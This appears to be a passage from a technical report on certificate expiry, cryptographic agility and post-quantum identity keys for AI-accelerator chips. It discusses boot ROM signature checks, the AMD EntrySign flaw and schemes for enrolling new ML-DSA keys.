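The comparison with PCs is weaker for the accelerator's own firmware check. A PC keeps its trusted certificates in memory that an authorised update can rewrite, so Microsoft could add the 2023 certificates beside the old ones. An accelerator's fuses hold a hash of the maker's key. The hash has no expiry date, so the check can't fail through expiry, but the maker also can't replace the hash with an update.

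### For and against a near-permanent date

Renewing a device certificate cannot give the chip a fresh key, which is the usual argument for setting the certificate to expire in the year 9999. However, the maker could sign the renewed certificate with a stronger algorithm. This would make the certificate harder to forge but would not protect the chip's own key.

Expiry can also disable working hardware, as it did with Chromecasts. Google took eight days to fix the devices that owners had not reset. Without attestation for that long, an operator of 10,000 GPUs would lose 80,000 GPU-days of confidential computing. Supporters of finite dates can blame poor preparation, since Google could have installed the 2045 certificate at any time before March 2025 without owners noticing. But such preparation requires a maker to keep track of old products for a decade.

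In *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration*, McAllister (2025) criticises the common practice of giving each consumer device one long-lived certificate and never renewing it. McAllister works for DigiCert, which sells certificates and tools for managing them and would profit from more frequent renewal. The argument for an expiry date is that it forces the maker to review whether it should still vouch for old products. Microsoft used its deadline to replace a whole generation of certificates and to separate two kinds of trust that the 2011 set had combined, but Google seems to have missed its deadline. A maker can instead schedule a review every three years, without making every chip fail if it forgets one.

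Another objection is that old algorithms and mistakes stay trusted when nothing expires. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (July 2026) described 11 old boot programs that let attackers bypass Secure Boot. PCs had kept accepting their signatures for years. Where firmware doesn't check dates, someone has to find and revoke each bad program. That is a serious drawback, but an expiry date chosen at the factory would not have been a good substitute. Nobody knows in 2026 whether an algorithm will fail in 2029 or 2045, so a date set too early would retire good chips and one set too late would leave verifiers exposed. Verifiers can stop accepting an algorithm the day they learn it is broken, provided they follow the news and can change their software.

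A near-permanent certificate also means that the maker must publish revocation information for decades. Richardson points out that even a device with a short working life can create a long obligation if it spends decades in a warehouse first. The maker can't always end this duty by signing a final revocation list with a distant expiry date. For example, in the Chromecast code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a revocation list can't remain valid beyond the expiry of the certificates that support it. Signing a list every few months takes little effort compared with designing a chip, but it's harder to make sure that somebody remains responsible for it.

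If the maker goes out of business, there may be nobody left who is responsible for the chip's certificate. A finite expiry date then makes the owner's position worse, because a company that no longer exists cannot renew anything. Critics of near-permanent dates nevertheless see this risk as a reason for a finite date, since they think an identity shouldn't outlive the company that vouches for it. A better precaution than a finite date is to sign revocation lists with a separate key and arrange for an industry body to take that key over. The body could withdraw identities but not create new ones. Richardson also describes makers that use a top-level key to sign enough lower authorities to cover the key's expected lifespan, then destroy it. This prevents theft of the key from a bankrupt company, but it also means the key can't be used to renew the authorities below it.

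On balance, it seems better to give the chip's own certificate a near-permanent expiry date, as long as verifiers have another way to stop trusting it. The case is weaker for intermediate certificates, because a maker can renew one by publishing a single file, and a thief with an intermediate key could certify any number of fake chips.

### Designs between the two extremes

One option is the onboarding arrangement described earlier, in which the owner issues short-lived certificates for everyday work and uses the factory identity only to admit the chip. Richardson lists several protocols for admitting a device in this way. For an accelerator, the process could run as follows:

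1. The chip proves its identity with the factory key, and the owner's system checks the maker's chain.
2. The chip creates a second key pair and asks the owner's certificate authority to certify it.
3. The authority issues a certificate valid for, say, 30 days.
4. Before it expires, the chip uses its current working key to request the next one.

After the first step, the maker's certificate chain can expire without interrupting daily work, as long as the chip doesn't miss a renewal and everyday systems don't check the factory certificate at every connection. A 2014 change to Chromium limited the life of the certificates that Chromecasts used for individual connections, but Google's apps still checked the long-lived identity too, so the short-lived certificates did not prevent the outage.

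A chip registry could issue the working certificates instead of the owner. It could also store each chip's public key at the first successful check. If the maker's chain expired in 2031, the registry could still recognise the chip by having it sign a nonce and checking the signature against the stored key. This would work after a sale, unlike certificates from the previous owner, but only for chips that the registry had checked before the chain expired. It would also fail if someone could forge signatures under the chip's algorithm.

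The maker can also reissue certificates. In the earlier example, where a GPU's intermediate certificate expired in March 2031, the maker could sign a new intermediate certificate in 2030 with the same name and key and an expiry date in 2045. Every GPU of that model would pass verification again once verifiers had the new certificate. If the device certificates themselves had expired, the maker would have to sign a new one for each chip. It could use a database of public keys to do this without contacting the chips, but it would have to get each certificate to the right owner. Reusing an intermediate key also gives thieves and codebreakers more time to attack it. The Chromecast authority's key will have been in service for about 30 years by 2045, much longer than its original certificate allowed.

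Replacing a root is harder, because each verifier holds its own copy of the root certificate. Cross-signing lets an old and a new root work side by side. A certificate authority creates an additional certificate for a public key that another authority has already certified, so that a verifier can follow the chain to either root. Suppose Nvidia retires root A in favour of root B:

- Root B signs a certificate for an old intermediate authority. Verifiers that trust only B can now check older GPUs.
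- Root A signs a certificate for root B. Verifiers that have not yet installed B can now check newer GPUs.

Neither certificate requires any change to the chips. Cross-signing changes only which authority certifies a key, so it cannot help if an algorithm further down the chain is broken. The maker would then have to certify a key that uses a new algorithm.

Verifiers still need time to install the new root. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's domain name system, provides a precedent. Its operators plan to change its root key about every three years, and they announce each new key several years before first using it. Device makers can therefore build in keys that will stay valid for up to five years, according to Richardson, and devices that stay online can pick up later keys automatically. A device that has been switched off for many years may recognise none of the current keys,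 and may then be unable to verify the address of the server that holds its update. A verifier on an isolated network could likewise miss a change of accelerator root, so its operator would need to install the new root by hand.

Finally, verifiers can set their own cut-off dates. A bank might refuse to put confidential data on any GPU with an elliptic-curve identity after 2032, while an export registry might accept the same identity for longer because a weak match is more useful to it than none. Neither needs the maker to reissue anything, and both can bring the date forward after a new attack. But the same chip would pass one check and fail another, and its owner might find this out only when trying to sell it. Verifiers could reduce that risk by publishing their cut-off dates several years ahead, so that buyers could factor them into the price.

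## What can and cannot be changed after a chip is made

A verifier can stop accepting elliptic-curve signatures by changing a setting. A chip that can't produce any other kind then can't prove its identity to that verifier. Whether a chip can switch to a new algorithm depends on which of its parts contain the old one.

Cryptographic agility is the ability to switch algorithms. Current guidance on it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose signature standards most chip makers follow. The white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and firmware "while preserving security and ongoing operations". A June 2026 update kept this definition. For a computer system, agility means being able to adopt new algorithms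 and stop using vulnerable ones without disrupting the system. In slides for a NIST workshop, Giraud gives a simpler test for products, under which a product is crypto-agile if its maker can update its algorithms without recalling or replacing it.

Removing an old algorithm usually takes longer than adding a new one. NIST standardised the AES cipher in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. In 2005 researchers found that the hash function SHA-1 was weaker than intended, and NIST recommends completing the move away from it by the end of 2030. Each of these transitions takes more than twice the ten-year life an accelerator might have.

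### Layer by layer

| Layer | Can it change after manufacture? | Who can change it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device secret | No | Nobody | A new chip |
| Fused hash of the maker's public key | Only by filling spare fuses, if the chip has any | The maker, usually through firmware that the owner installs | One spare slot each time, with no way back |
| Boot ROM code | No | The maker, but only in chips not yet built | A new version of the chip |
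| Fixed signature circuits | No, but firmware can do the same work without them | The maker, through firmware | Slower signatures and more memory |
| Firmware | Yes | The maker signs it and the owner installs it | Testing, a restart and new attestation keys |
| Certificates | Yes | The maker's certificate authority | Delivery to everyone who needs them |
| Verifier software | Yes | Each verifier's operator | Coordination among many operators |

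A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but never back, so the maker can't overwrite one fused hash with another. About half of the 384 bits in a hash are 1s, and a new key's hash would fit over the old one only if it also had a 1 in each of those roughly 192 places. The chance of that is about 1 in 2¹⁹², so each new hash needs its own unused fuses.

A leaked device secret is worse, because the chip's identity depends on it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the equivalent secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software. AMD had protected the security-critical fuses against reading but not properly against writing. Anyone with a processor's secret can produce valid attestation reports for any firmware version. An update might prevent further thefts, but it can't give the processor a new secret.

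Barker and colleagues note that functions built into a chip are well protected from attackers because nobody can change them. For the same reason, the owner has to replace the chip if it has a design error or needs a different algorithm. Many devices also support only one RSA key size, so they have to be replaced if the required size increases during their lifetime. NIST, for example, required RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits in 2000 and raised the minimum to 2,048 in 2013.

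Many chips also have circuits that speed up the arithmetic for one kind of signature. In *Crypto Agility for Embedded Systems* (2025), Azouaoui, Bos and their colleagues at the chip maker NXP point out that a device can receive new firmware but not more hardware acceleration. Different algorithms use such different mathematics that a chip has no room for circuits to speed up all of them.

New firmware can do the arithmetic on an ordinary processor core instead, and judging by NXP's figures, this is often fast enough. NXP reports timings for ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for signatures designed to resist attack by quantum computers. On a small 200 MHz processor, one signature at ML-DSA's middle strength took 31 milliseconds and 69 kB of memory. A version written to save memory took 119 milliseconds and 7 kB. Either speed would be acceptable for a chip that signs an occasional attestation report.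 Memory is more likely to be the obstacle, since nobody can add it to a finished root of trust, and the NXP researchers say size is often a bigger problem than speed.

Firmware is the lowest layer that a maker can freely change on a chip already in use. But if the new firmware introduces a new identity algorithm, the maker also has to certify a new key for every chip.

Certificates and verifier software are easier to change, but they can keep an old algorithm in use. Barker and colleagues observe that the signature on a certificate authority's own certificate often has to last for decades. If a verifier drops the algorithm used for that signature, it has to reject every certificate the authority has issued. One old intermediate certificate for a GPU model could therefore force every verifier to keep supporting its algorithm until the last of those GPUs is switched off.

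### Why the first firmware check is the hardest to change

Suppose a GPU's boot ROM can check only elliptic-curve signatures. In 2031 the maker writes new firmware that contains an ML-DSA verifier and requires an ML-DSA signature on everything the chip loads after it. The maker still has to sign this firmware with its elliptic-curve key, because the ROM would reject it otherwise. Once the update is installed, every check except the first uses ML-DSA.

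An attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures can bypass the update. The attacker writes firmware without the ML-DSA verifier, forges the signature that the ROM expects, and puts this firmware in the GPU's flash memory. The ROM accepts it at the next start. The later checks never run because the attacker's firmware has replaced the code that performs them.

The only real fix is to change the first start-up check, which is in ROM. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) therefore recommends putting post-quantum signatures into the start-up sequence "at the earliest possible level". Azouaoui and colleagues write that hardware roots of trust "cannot be crypto agile" and need algorithms that stay secure for the device's whole life. Barker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about start-up checks, and advise designers to choose the most conservative version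 of any function that cannot be updated.

Makers of programmable chips face the same limit. Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* describes a security processor that starts from fixed ROM, which authenticates the processor's firmware. The firmware can then run the latest algorithms to check whatever loads next. Altera calls this crypto agility. The term is fair for the later stages, but the fixed ROM still performs the first check.

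The attacker still needs a way to put firmware on the chip. This is an obstacle for someone attacking over the internet, but not for the server's owner, who can usually rewrite its flash memory and may be the party that a verifier doesn't trust.

Attestation can sometimes detect forged firmware that the ROM accepts, because the forged firmware has a different hash. But the verifier gets that hash from a report signed with the chip's identity key. If that key also uses elliptic curves, the forger can compute it and sign a false report. An ML-DSA identity key beneath the updatable firmware could therefore let a remote verifier detect forged firmware even on a chip whose first check is out of date, though it wouldn't stop the firmware from running.

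The ROM's algorithm also has to stay secure for longer than any one chip lasts. According to Azouaoui and colleagues, a year can pass between freezing the code and delivering the first chips to customers. If a maker freezes its ROM in January 2027 and delivers chips from January 2028 to January 2031, and the last chips work for ten years, the algorithm has to stay secure until January 2041, 14 years after the freeze.

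### What designers can provide in advance

The simplest provision is a set of spare key slots with revocation bits. Each slot has fuses for a key hash and one more fuse that marks the key as revoked. If someone steals the maker's first signing key, the maker issues firmware that is signed with the second key and burns the first slot's revocation bit. From then on, the ROM rejects anything signed with the stolen key. D'Onghia and Lioy consider key revocation essential for post-quantum start-up checks as well.

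However, spare keys don't help if they all use the same algorithm and that algorithm is broken. The ROM must also be able to verify signatures made with a different algorithm. The ROM in OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, can check both elliptic-curve signatures and SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature built only from hash functions. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, a blog post from zeroRISC, which works on OpenTitan, explains the decision. The chips might be in use for 5, 10 or even 20 years, so their designers wanted protection against quantum computers from the start, even though no quantum computer could yet break an elliptic-curve signature.

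The first OpenTitan chips came back from the factory before NIST had published the final SLH-DSA standard, so their ROM contains the version that NIST was considering in the third round of its competition. The team planned to match the final standard in the next production run. The earlier chips will always need signatures in the older form, so whoever signs their firmware has to keep separate tools for them.

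A chip with two verifiers also needs a rule for choosing between them. An attacker need only break the weaker algorithm if the ROM accepts either signature, but has to break both if the ROM requires both. A third option is a selector fuse. The ROM accepts the old algorithm while the fuse is 0 and requires the new one once it is 1. Assigning the new algorithm to 1 prevents an attacker from restoring the old setting, because the fuse can't be changed back to 0.

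The maker has to burn the selector before the old algorithm fails. Once it has failed, an attacker's firmware may reach the chip first, and the ROM cannot distinguish it from the maker's. Chips in warehouses or on isolated networks are the most likely to miss the change. A selector also carries some risk if the new algorithm turns out to be weaker, since the chip can't go back to the old one. Requiring both signatures avoids that problem but makes every firmware file larger and every start slower.

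Storing a hash of the maker's public key makes the fuses more adaptable. An elliptic-curve key of the size that NXP lists takes 48 bytes, and an ML-DSA key of similar strength takes 1,952, but a 384-bit hash takes 48 bytes for either key. The OpenTitan team noted that ML-DSA keys were too large for its chips' one-time-programmable memory, but that a hash would fit if the full key came with the signature. The same fuses can then support either kind of key, provided the ROM has the matching verifier.

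Some hardware can also be changed after manufacture. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange, and designers can build small blocks of the same kind into other chips. Eames describes an Intel proposal for a separate security die that combines such blocks with a general-purpose processor core. The die would be part of Intel products, but the customer would control its final design. Chen, in slides published by NIST, lists FPGA accelerators and a cheaper approach, reusing arithmetic circuits designed for RSA to run lattice-based algorithms such as ML-DSA.

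Reconfigurable circuits let a maker add acceleration for algorithms that did not exist when it designed the chip. Something fixed still has to perform the first check, because the data that configures the circuits comes from outside and must be authenticated. Reconfigurable circuits also take up more area than fixed circuits for the same job, which is a drawback in a chip whose buyers mainly want computing power.

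These features are useful only if designers also leave spare capacity. Cars last at least as long as accelerators, and *Automotive HSMs* (2026) examines the security modules inside them. It lists boot ROM, key slots and memory among the resources that current designs size for today's algorithms, and recommends explicitly planning room for larger keys and heavier computation. OpenTitan's ROM is only 32 kB, so each verifier in it leaves less room for anything else.

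### What agility costs

Each extra verifier adds code to the ROM, and a mistake there lasts as long as the chip. Azouaoui and colleagues say that agility inherently gives attackers more to attack in many kinds of hardware. Similarly, Barker and colleagues say that optional features in protocols add complexity and that some of the code rarely runs. A backup verifier in ROM is an extreme case of rarely run code, because it might go unused for eight years and then have to work correctly on every chip.

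Even carefully reviewed roots of trust contain mistakes. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, used AI agents to search the firmware and hardware designs of Caliptra and two other open projects, including OpenTitan. Maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. The researchers also studied 34 bugs already fixed in Caliptra's core firmware, 15 of which involved missing authorisation, faulty authentication, faulty signature checks or a gap between checking something and using it. Most of the 64 new bugs are less alarming than they may sound, because at least 37 were in firmware that a maker can update and some were missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker can also tamper physically with the chip. MacDonald and colleagues did not test whether supporting more algorithms leads to more bugs, but their findings make it hard to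 argue that extra ROM code adds no risk.

Supporting two algorithms also makes *downgrade attacks* possible, in which an attacker forces a system that supports a strong algorithm to use a weaker one. Suppose a GPU and a verifier both support ML-DSA and elliptic curves, and begin by exchanging lists of supported algorithms. An attacker on the network deletes ML-DSA from both lists. Each side receives a list without ML-DSA and falls back to elliptic-curve signatures, which the attacker can forge.

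The usual defence is to authenticate the exchange of lists, so that both sides can detect a change. Barker and colleagues warn that this fails if the algorithm protecting the exchange is itself weak, and that a protocol with only one such algorithm has a serious problem if researchers break it. A simpler defence is for the verifier to refuse elliptic-curve signatures from any chip model that it knows supports ML-DSA. The corresponding defence inside the chip is to burn the selector fuse. Until then, adding ML-DSA to the ROM gives no protection against someone who can forge the old signatures.

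Another kind of downgrade replaces new firmware with an older version that the maker also signed. The old signature is still valid, so the ROM needs a record of the oldest version it should accept. Fuses can hold this record, but not as an ordinary binary number, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, and a burned fuse can't be reset. A fuse counter instead burns one more bit at each step, so 64 fuses allow 64 increases. Makers therefore raise the minimum version only for serious flaws, and older versions released since the last increase can still be installed.

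AMD's Milan processors use a different method, which ties the attestation key to the firmware version. The boot ROM starts with the root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware with security version 20 receives keys based on s₂₀. It can hash s₂₀ to get s₁₉ and earlier values, but it can't compute s₂₁. An attacker who installs version 20 and takes control of it therefore can't sign a report that appears to come from version 21. AMD's earlier design used the same attestation key for every version, so an attacker could install old firmware, extract the key and impersonate the latest version. Each updatable layer has version numbers from 0 to 255, which is ample, but the scheme fails if anyone extracts s₂₅₅. Shen and Qin recovered that secret, in an attack that began with a boot ROM flaw AMD had acknowledged in 2021, five years earlier.

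### EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's signature check

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's main processors that meant AMD had to replace an algorithm built into the silicon. These processors are not AI accelerators, but they run many of the servers that contain them. The flaw concerned *microcode*, the low-level instructions that connect a program's machine code to the processor's circuits. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*, each processor leaves the factory with a basic version in ROM. AMD can issue signed patches for it, but the machine has to reload them at every restart.

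The check on these patches resembled the firmware check described earlier. The processor computed a short value from the public key supplied with a patch, to confirm that the key was AMD's, and another from the patch itself, to check the signature. Both steps needed a secure hash function. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), citing Google's write-up, reports that AMD had used AES-CMAC instead.

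AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes made by anyone without the key. It isn't designed to stop someone who has the key from finding two different messages with the same code, whereas a hash function must make this impractical for everyone. Every affected processor also needed the same key, so extracting it from one would expose them all. Extraction turned out to be unnecessary, because the researchers found that the key from an old processor was a worked example in a NIST publication and that AMD had kept using it for several generations. With it, they could make the processors accept substitute public keys and microcode patches that AMD had never signed.

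AMD used RSA signatures, and nobody had broken RSA. Neither longer RSA keys nor a post-quantum signature would have helped as long as the processor still used AES-CMAC to recognise the key. A designer who wants an agile signature check also has to consider the hash.

An attacker needed administrator access to the machine, which a cloud operator has. The operator could then use altered microcode to defeat the protection AMD's confidential computing gives customers' virtual machines. AMD rated the flaw high severity. Google's advisory, reposted by Openwall (2025), listed the first four generations of AMD's Zen processors as affected, and AMD added the fifth in April 2025. In June, the *Security Center* of the server maker MiTAC relayed AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

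AMD could not simply switch to a proper hash function because the faulty check was in the processor's ROM. It could supply a better check as a microcode patch, but the old check would have to approve that patch, and an attacker could load a malicious one first. AMD solved this using the AMD Secure Processor, a smaller processor within the main one that has its own boot ROM and runs before the main cores. AMD changed the microcode check to use a secure hash function and updated the Secure Processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any patch. The new check has to be put in place at every start because the original ROM still contains AES-CMAC.

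The repair worked only because a component that ran earlier had its own sound signature check. If an accelerator has a single root of trust and the fault is in that root's first check, no earlier component exists to correct it.

The repair also depended on many other companies. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the flaw was announced publicly on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. Owners then needed a new BIOS, the start-up firmware on a server's main board, from the board's manufacturer. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3019, February 2025* (2025) lists a different BIOS version for each generation of its boards. MiTAC published a notice in June. For the newest server processors, the part of the fix that protects confidential computing was not due until April.

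Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system can't fully fix the flaw by itself. A machine with an old BIOS can't load newer microcode, because AMD now signs it in a format that the old check doesn't recognise. Such machines have to stay on the last compatible release, from October 2025, so they miss later microcode fixes, including those for unrelated flaws. Linux developers had to write code to detect whether a machine can load the newer microcode. By April 2026, more than a year after the disclosure, Ubuntu had included this code in its newest version but was still working on older ones.

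Customers who rent these machines can't inspect the BIOS, so AMD tells them to look for the fixed version in the attestation report. Soon after news of the flaw leaked in January 2025, a member of the security mailing list asked whether an attacker could undo the fix by going back to an older version. An operator can reinstall an old BIOS, but the versioned attestation keys should prevent the machine from producing a valid report that shows the fix. This protection fails on Milan processors because someone who has extracted the root secret can sign a report for any version, so customers can't tell from the attestation report alone whether a Milan server has been repaired.

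## Giving a new identity key to a chip already in use

The unique device secret in a chip's fuses is a string of random bits that isn't tied to any signature algorithm. Firmware that can access the secret, or a value computed from it, can generate a key for an algorithm that didn't exist when the chip was built. It is harder to convince verifiers that the new key belongs to the old chip.

### Deriving a new key from the old secret

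The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, version 2.1, shows how one secret can supply keys for two algorithms. The ROM computes a CDI from the unique device secret (UDS) and then a separate seed for each algorithm:

CDI = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

elliptic-curve seed = KDF(CDI, "idevid_ecc_key")

ML-DSA seed = KDF(CDI, "idevid_mldsa_key")

KDF is a key derivation function based on HMAC, and the words in quotation marks are fixed labels. A different label gives an unrelated output, so a designer can support another algorithm by adding a label.

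The function works in only one direction. Someone who breaks elliptic-curve cryptography can compute the chip's elliptic-curve private key from its certificate, but can't work back from that key to the CDI. The ML-DSA key therefore stays secret even though both keys come from the same fuses.

The chip can store a 32-byte seed and regenerate its ML-DSA private key whenever it needs to sign, instead of storing the full key, which takes 2,560 bytes in the smallest version of the algorithm. Reddy (2026) suggests this for device identity keys in *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a draft guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Regenerating the key takes little time with ML-DSA but much longer with SLH-DSA. Anyone who steals the seed can regenerate the key, so the seed needs the same protection as the key. A chip that keeps only the full key can't recover the seed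 later, which can be a problem if its next security module accepts only seeds.

Reddy also recommends encrypted backups of seeds in case the hardware fails. Backups make sense for a key that protects data, but an identity key is supposed to show which piece of hardware is responding, so a maker has good reason not to allow copies.

The chip also needs enough memory, as NXP's figures for ML-DSA showed. According to Reddy, a straightforward version of ML-DSA-87, the strongest variant, needs at least 79 KB to sign. About 57 KB of that holds a public matrix, which firmware can generate piece by piece instead of storing whole. Signing time varies because ML-DSA discards any attempt whose output might leak information about the key and starts again. ML-DSA-87 needs 3.9 attempts on average, but nearly 1 signature in 100 needs more than 16. If each attempt took 30 milliseconds, signing would usually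 take about a tenth of a second, but a verifier should allow half a second or longer.

### When the boot ROM locks the secret away

New firmware can't use a secret that the ROM has already erased. In the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification for version 1.0, the identity key uses only elliptic curves. As is usual with DICE, the ROM erases the device secret and passes on only a CDI that depends on the firmware's hash. It also overwrites the CDI behind the identity key and clears the identity private key. This protects the permanent identity from flaws in the firmware, but it prevents an update from giving the chip a permanent post-quantum identity.

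A maker could still try to derive an ML-DSA key from the firmware's own CDI. Caliptra keeps its CDIs in a vault that feeds its cryptographic circuits, so ML-DSA code running as firmware would also need a way to get a seed out. The resulting key would change whenever the maker changed the first updatable stage, its security version number or the keys that sign it. The chip would then no longer have the key that its certificate describes, which the Open Compute Project calls *certificate deactivation*. The certificate works again if someone restores the old firmware. A maker that took this route would want to put ML-DSA in a very small first updatable stage and then avoid changing that stage.

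Firmware updates can at least add new ways to certify such a key. Version 1.2 of the Caliptra firmware, which also runs on chips with the 1.0 ROM, added a certificate request for the elliptic-curve key of the first updatable stage.

OpenTitan gives updatable code more access. A circuit called the key manager holds the chip's root key and hides it from all software, according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*. But OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* shows the key manager passing a seed for the identity key through a register to the ROM extension, an updatable software stage that runs straight after the ROM. A new ROM extension could generate an ML-DSA key from such a seed, provided it erased the seed before later firmware ran.

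Caliptra 2.1 is a compromise between these designs. Its ROM still erases the device secret but leaves a chain of keys that survives firmware updates, similar to the versioned keys in AMD's Milan processors. An identity based on the key for security version 5 therefore survives an upgrade to version 6, and the maker can move the identity to the version 6 key if a flaw exposes the version 5 key.

Letting firmware derive a stable key creates a risk on chips whose ROM checks only elliptic-curve signatures. Once attackers can forge those signatures, they can load firmware that computes the new ML-DSA key and reads it out. A key that depends on the firmware's hash resists this attack, because forged firmware would derive a different key. But legitimate updates also change that key, so the chip's maker has to choose between keeping the same identity across updates and protecting it from forged firmware.

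### How the old key endorses the new one

A chip can sign a certificate request with its new key to show that it holds the private half. An impostor can do the same with a key of its own, so the maker also needs evidence that the request came from the chip. The Open Compute Project notes that SPDM's standard command for certificate requests doesn't provide this, and it has drafted a command that does. In the new version, a key that the maker already trusts signs the whole request. The Open Compute Project designed this for data-centre operators that issue their own certificates, but it would also suit a change of algorithm:

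1. The maker sends the chip a nonce and asks for a certificate request for an ML-DSA key.
2. The chip generates the key and signs the request with it.
3. The chip signs the request and the nonce together with its elliptic-curve attestation key, and returns them with its existing certificates.
4. The maker checks both signatures, the nonce and the old certificate chain. It also confirms that it hasn't already certified a different ML-DSA key for this chip.
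5. The maker's certificate authority issues a certificate for the new key, signed with a post-quantum algorithm, and enters it in a dated record.
6. Verifiers stop accepting the chip's elliptic-curve key.

The draft format also lists what the chip used to derive the new key, such as the first updatable stage of firmware, so the maker can tell which updates would deactivate the certificate.

After step 5, the new identity no longer depends on elliptic curves. Similarly, the Open Compute Project says that operators' certificates depend on the chip maker's certificate authority only when they are issued. If someone compromises that authority later, the operator can still rely on the chips it has already certified.

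The exchange is safe only while elliptic-curve cryptography is unbroken. Suppose researchers learn to break it in 2035. In 2036 a forger takes the public key from a GPU's certificate, computes the private key and generates a new ML-DSA key on a laptop. The forger then answers the maker's nonce with valid signatures. If the GPU has never enrolled, every check in step 4 passes, so the maker can't tell the forger from the real GPU. If the forger applies first, the maker may turn the real GPU away. But if the GPU enrolled in 2031, the maker already has its ML-DSA key on record and can refuse the forger.

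Every chip therefore has to enrol individually before the old algorithm is broken. A GPU that stays in a warehouse until then misses the deadline, even if the firmware it needs has been available for years. The maker also can't collect endorsements signed by the chips and convert them after the algorithm is broken, because a forger could by then create a backdated one. Each endorsement needs a post-quantum certificate or timestamp while elliptic curves are still secure.

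Estimates of when that period will end differ widely, and whoever first breaks elliptic curves may keep it secret. A maker should therefore close enrolment well before it expects a break. If it expected one in 2035, wanted a two-year margin and needed three years to reach most of its chips, it would have to start enrolling them by 2030.

### Other ways to vouch for a new key

The maker can avoid relying on the old key by certifying the new one before the chip leaves the factory. The CHIPS Alliance provides for two identity certificates on each newer Caliptra chip, one for an elliptic-curve key and one for an ML-DSA-87 key. A certificate authority on an isolated manufacturing network signs both. A maker that isn't ready to issue post-quantum certificates could instead record a 48-byte hash of each chip's future public key, or 48 MB for a million chips. The factory would need to know the algorithm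 and the exact key derivation in advance, because later firmware would have to reproduce the same key. An insider who could edit the records could add fake chips, so the maker should give the records a post-quantum timestamp.

Another option is to inspect each chip in person. A technician connects trusted equipment directly to the chip, checks the hardware and records its new key. This works even after elliptic-curve cryptography is broken, but at ten minutes a chip, a million chips would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. An owner could also bribe the technician or present a different chip. Stickers like those described in the Super Micro indictment would easily fool inspectors who rely on serial-number labels.

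The maker can also use a symmetric secret, meaning one that both it and the chip hold. The maker sends a nonce, and the chip replies with its new public key and

HMAC(secret, nonce ‖ new public key),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. The maker computes the same value and compares. No known quantum attack breaks HMAC in the way that one would break elliptic curves, so this method also works after the deadline.

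Intel did something similar with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that isolates sensitive programs on its processors. Intel kept a copy of one fused secret from each processor at an offline facility, which prepared challenges for Intel's online servers. A processor that answered its challenge correctly could obtain an attestation key, and Intel could replace that key after fixing a vulnerability. Intel staff said on the company's support forum that Intel does not keep the processor's other fused secret, the root seal key.

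Anyone who steals a maker's database of secrets can enrol a fake in place of any chip that hasn't yet enrolled. To limit the damage, the maker should store a value derived from the device secret using a label reserved for that purpose, so that a thief can't compute the chip's other keys. Verifiers also have to trust the maker, because nobody else can check the chip's answer. Some makers may have no copy of the device secret, because Caliptra 2.1 can generate it inside the chip. They then have to arrange for the chip to output a derived value during manufacture.

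| Method | Works after elliptic curves fail? | What has to exist beforehand | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by the old key | No | Firmware that can use both keys | Chips that miss the deadline |
| Factory records | Yes | A record of each chip's future public key | Altered records, or a wrong guess about the algorithm |
| Physical re-enrolment | Yes | Trained staff and access to the chips | Cost, bribery and substituted chips |
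| Stored symmetric secrets | Yes | A secret shared by the maker and each chip | Theft of the database |

For a large fleet, endorsing the new key with the old one is the cheapest of these methods if the maker starts early. Factory records are a better choice for chips not yet built. The other two methods are more useful as a fallback for chips that miss the deadline.

### Three chips after elliptic curves fail

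Suppose three GPUs are sold in 2027, each with a ROM that checks firmware using only elliptic-curve signatures. Researchers break elliptic-curve cryptography in 2035, and a buyer wants to check the GPUs in 2036.

GPU A's firmware can access a stable value derived from the device secret, and the GPU has enough memory for ML-DSA. Its maker releases an update in 2030, and the GPU enrols a new key in 2031. In 2036 the GPU signs the buyer's nonce with that key, and the buyer's software rejects elliptic-curve signatures from this model. If the concern is an outside forger, the signature is good evidence that this is the chip that enrolled. It is weaker evidence if the concern is the seller, who could have loaded forged firmware and copied the ML-DSA key. The GPU's report about its own firmware has the same weakness, because forged firmware could sign a false report.

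GPU B can use only elliptic curves, but its maker can sign a new certificate for its existing key with a post-quantum algorithm. If the maker has lost its record of the public key, the GPU may be able to supply it. On Caliptra 1.x, for example, a firmware command returns the identity public key, according to the CHIPS Alliance. The maker should request the key before 2035, because after that it can't be sure the reply comes from the GPU. In 2036 the new certificate still proves that the maker built a GPU with this serial number and public key, but it doesn't prove that this GPU signed the buyer's nonce, because anyone can compute the private key from the public key. Hiding the public key wouldn't help for long, since anyone who sees a message and its elliptic-curve signature can work out the public key from them.

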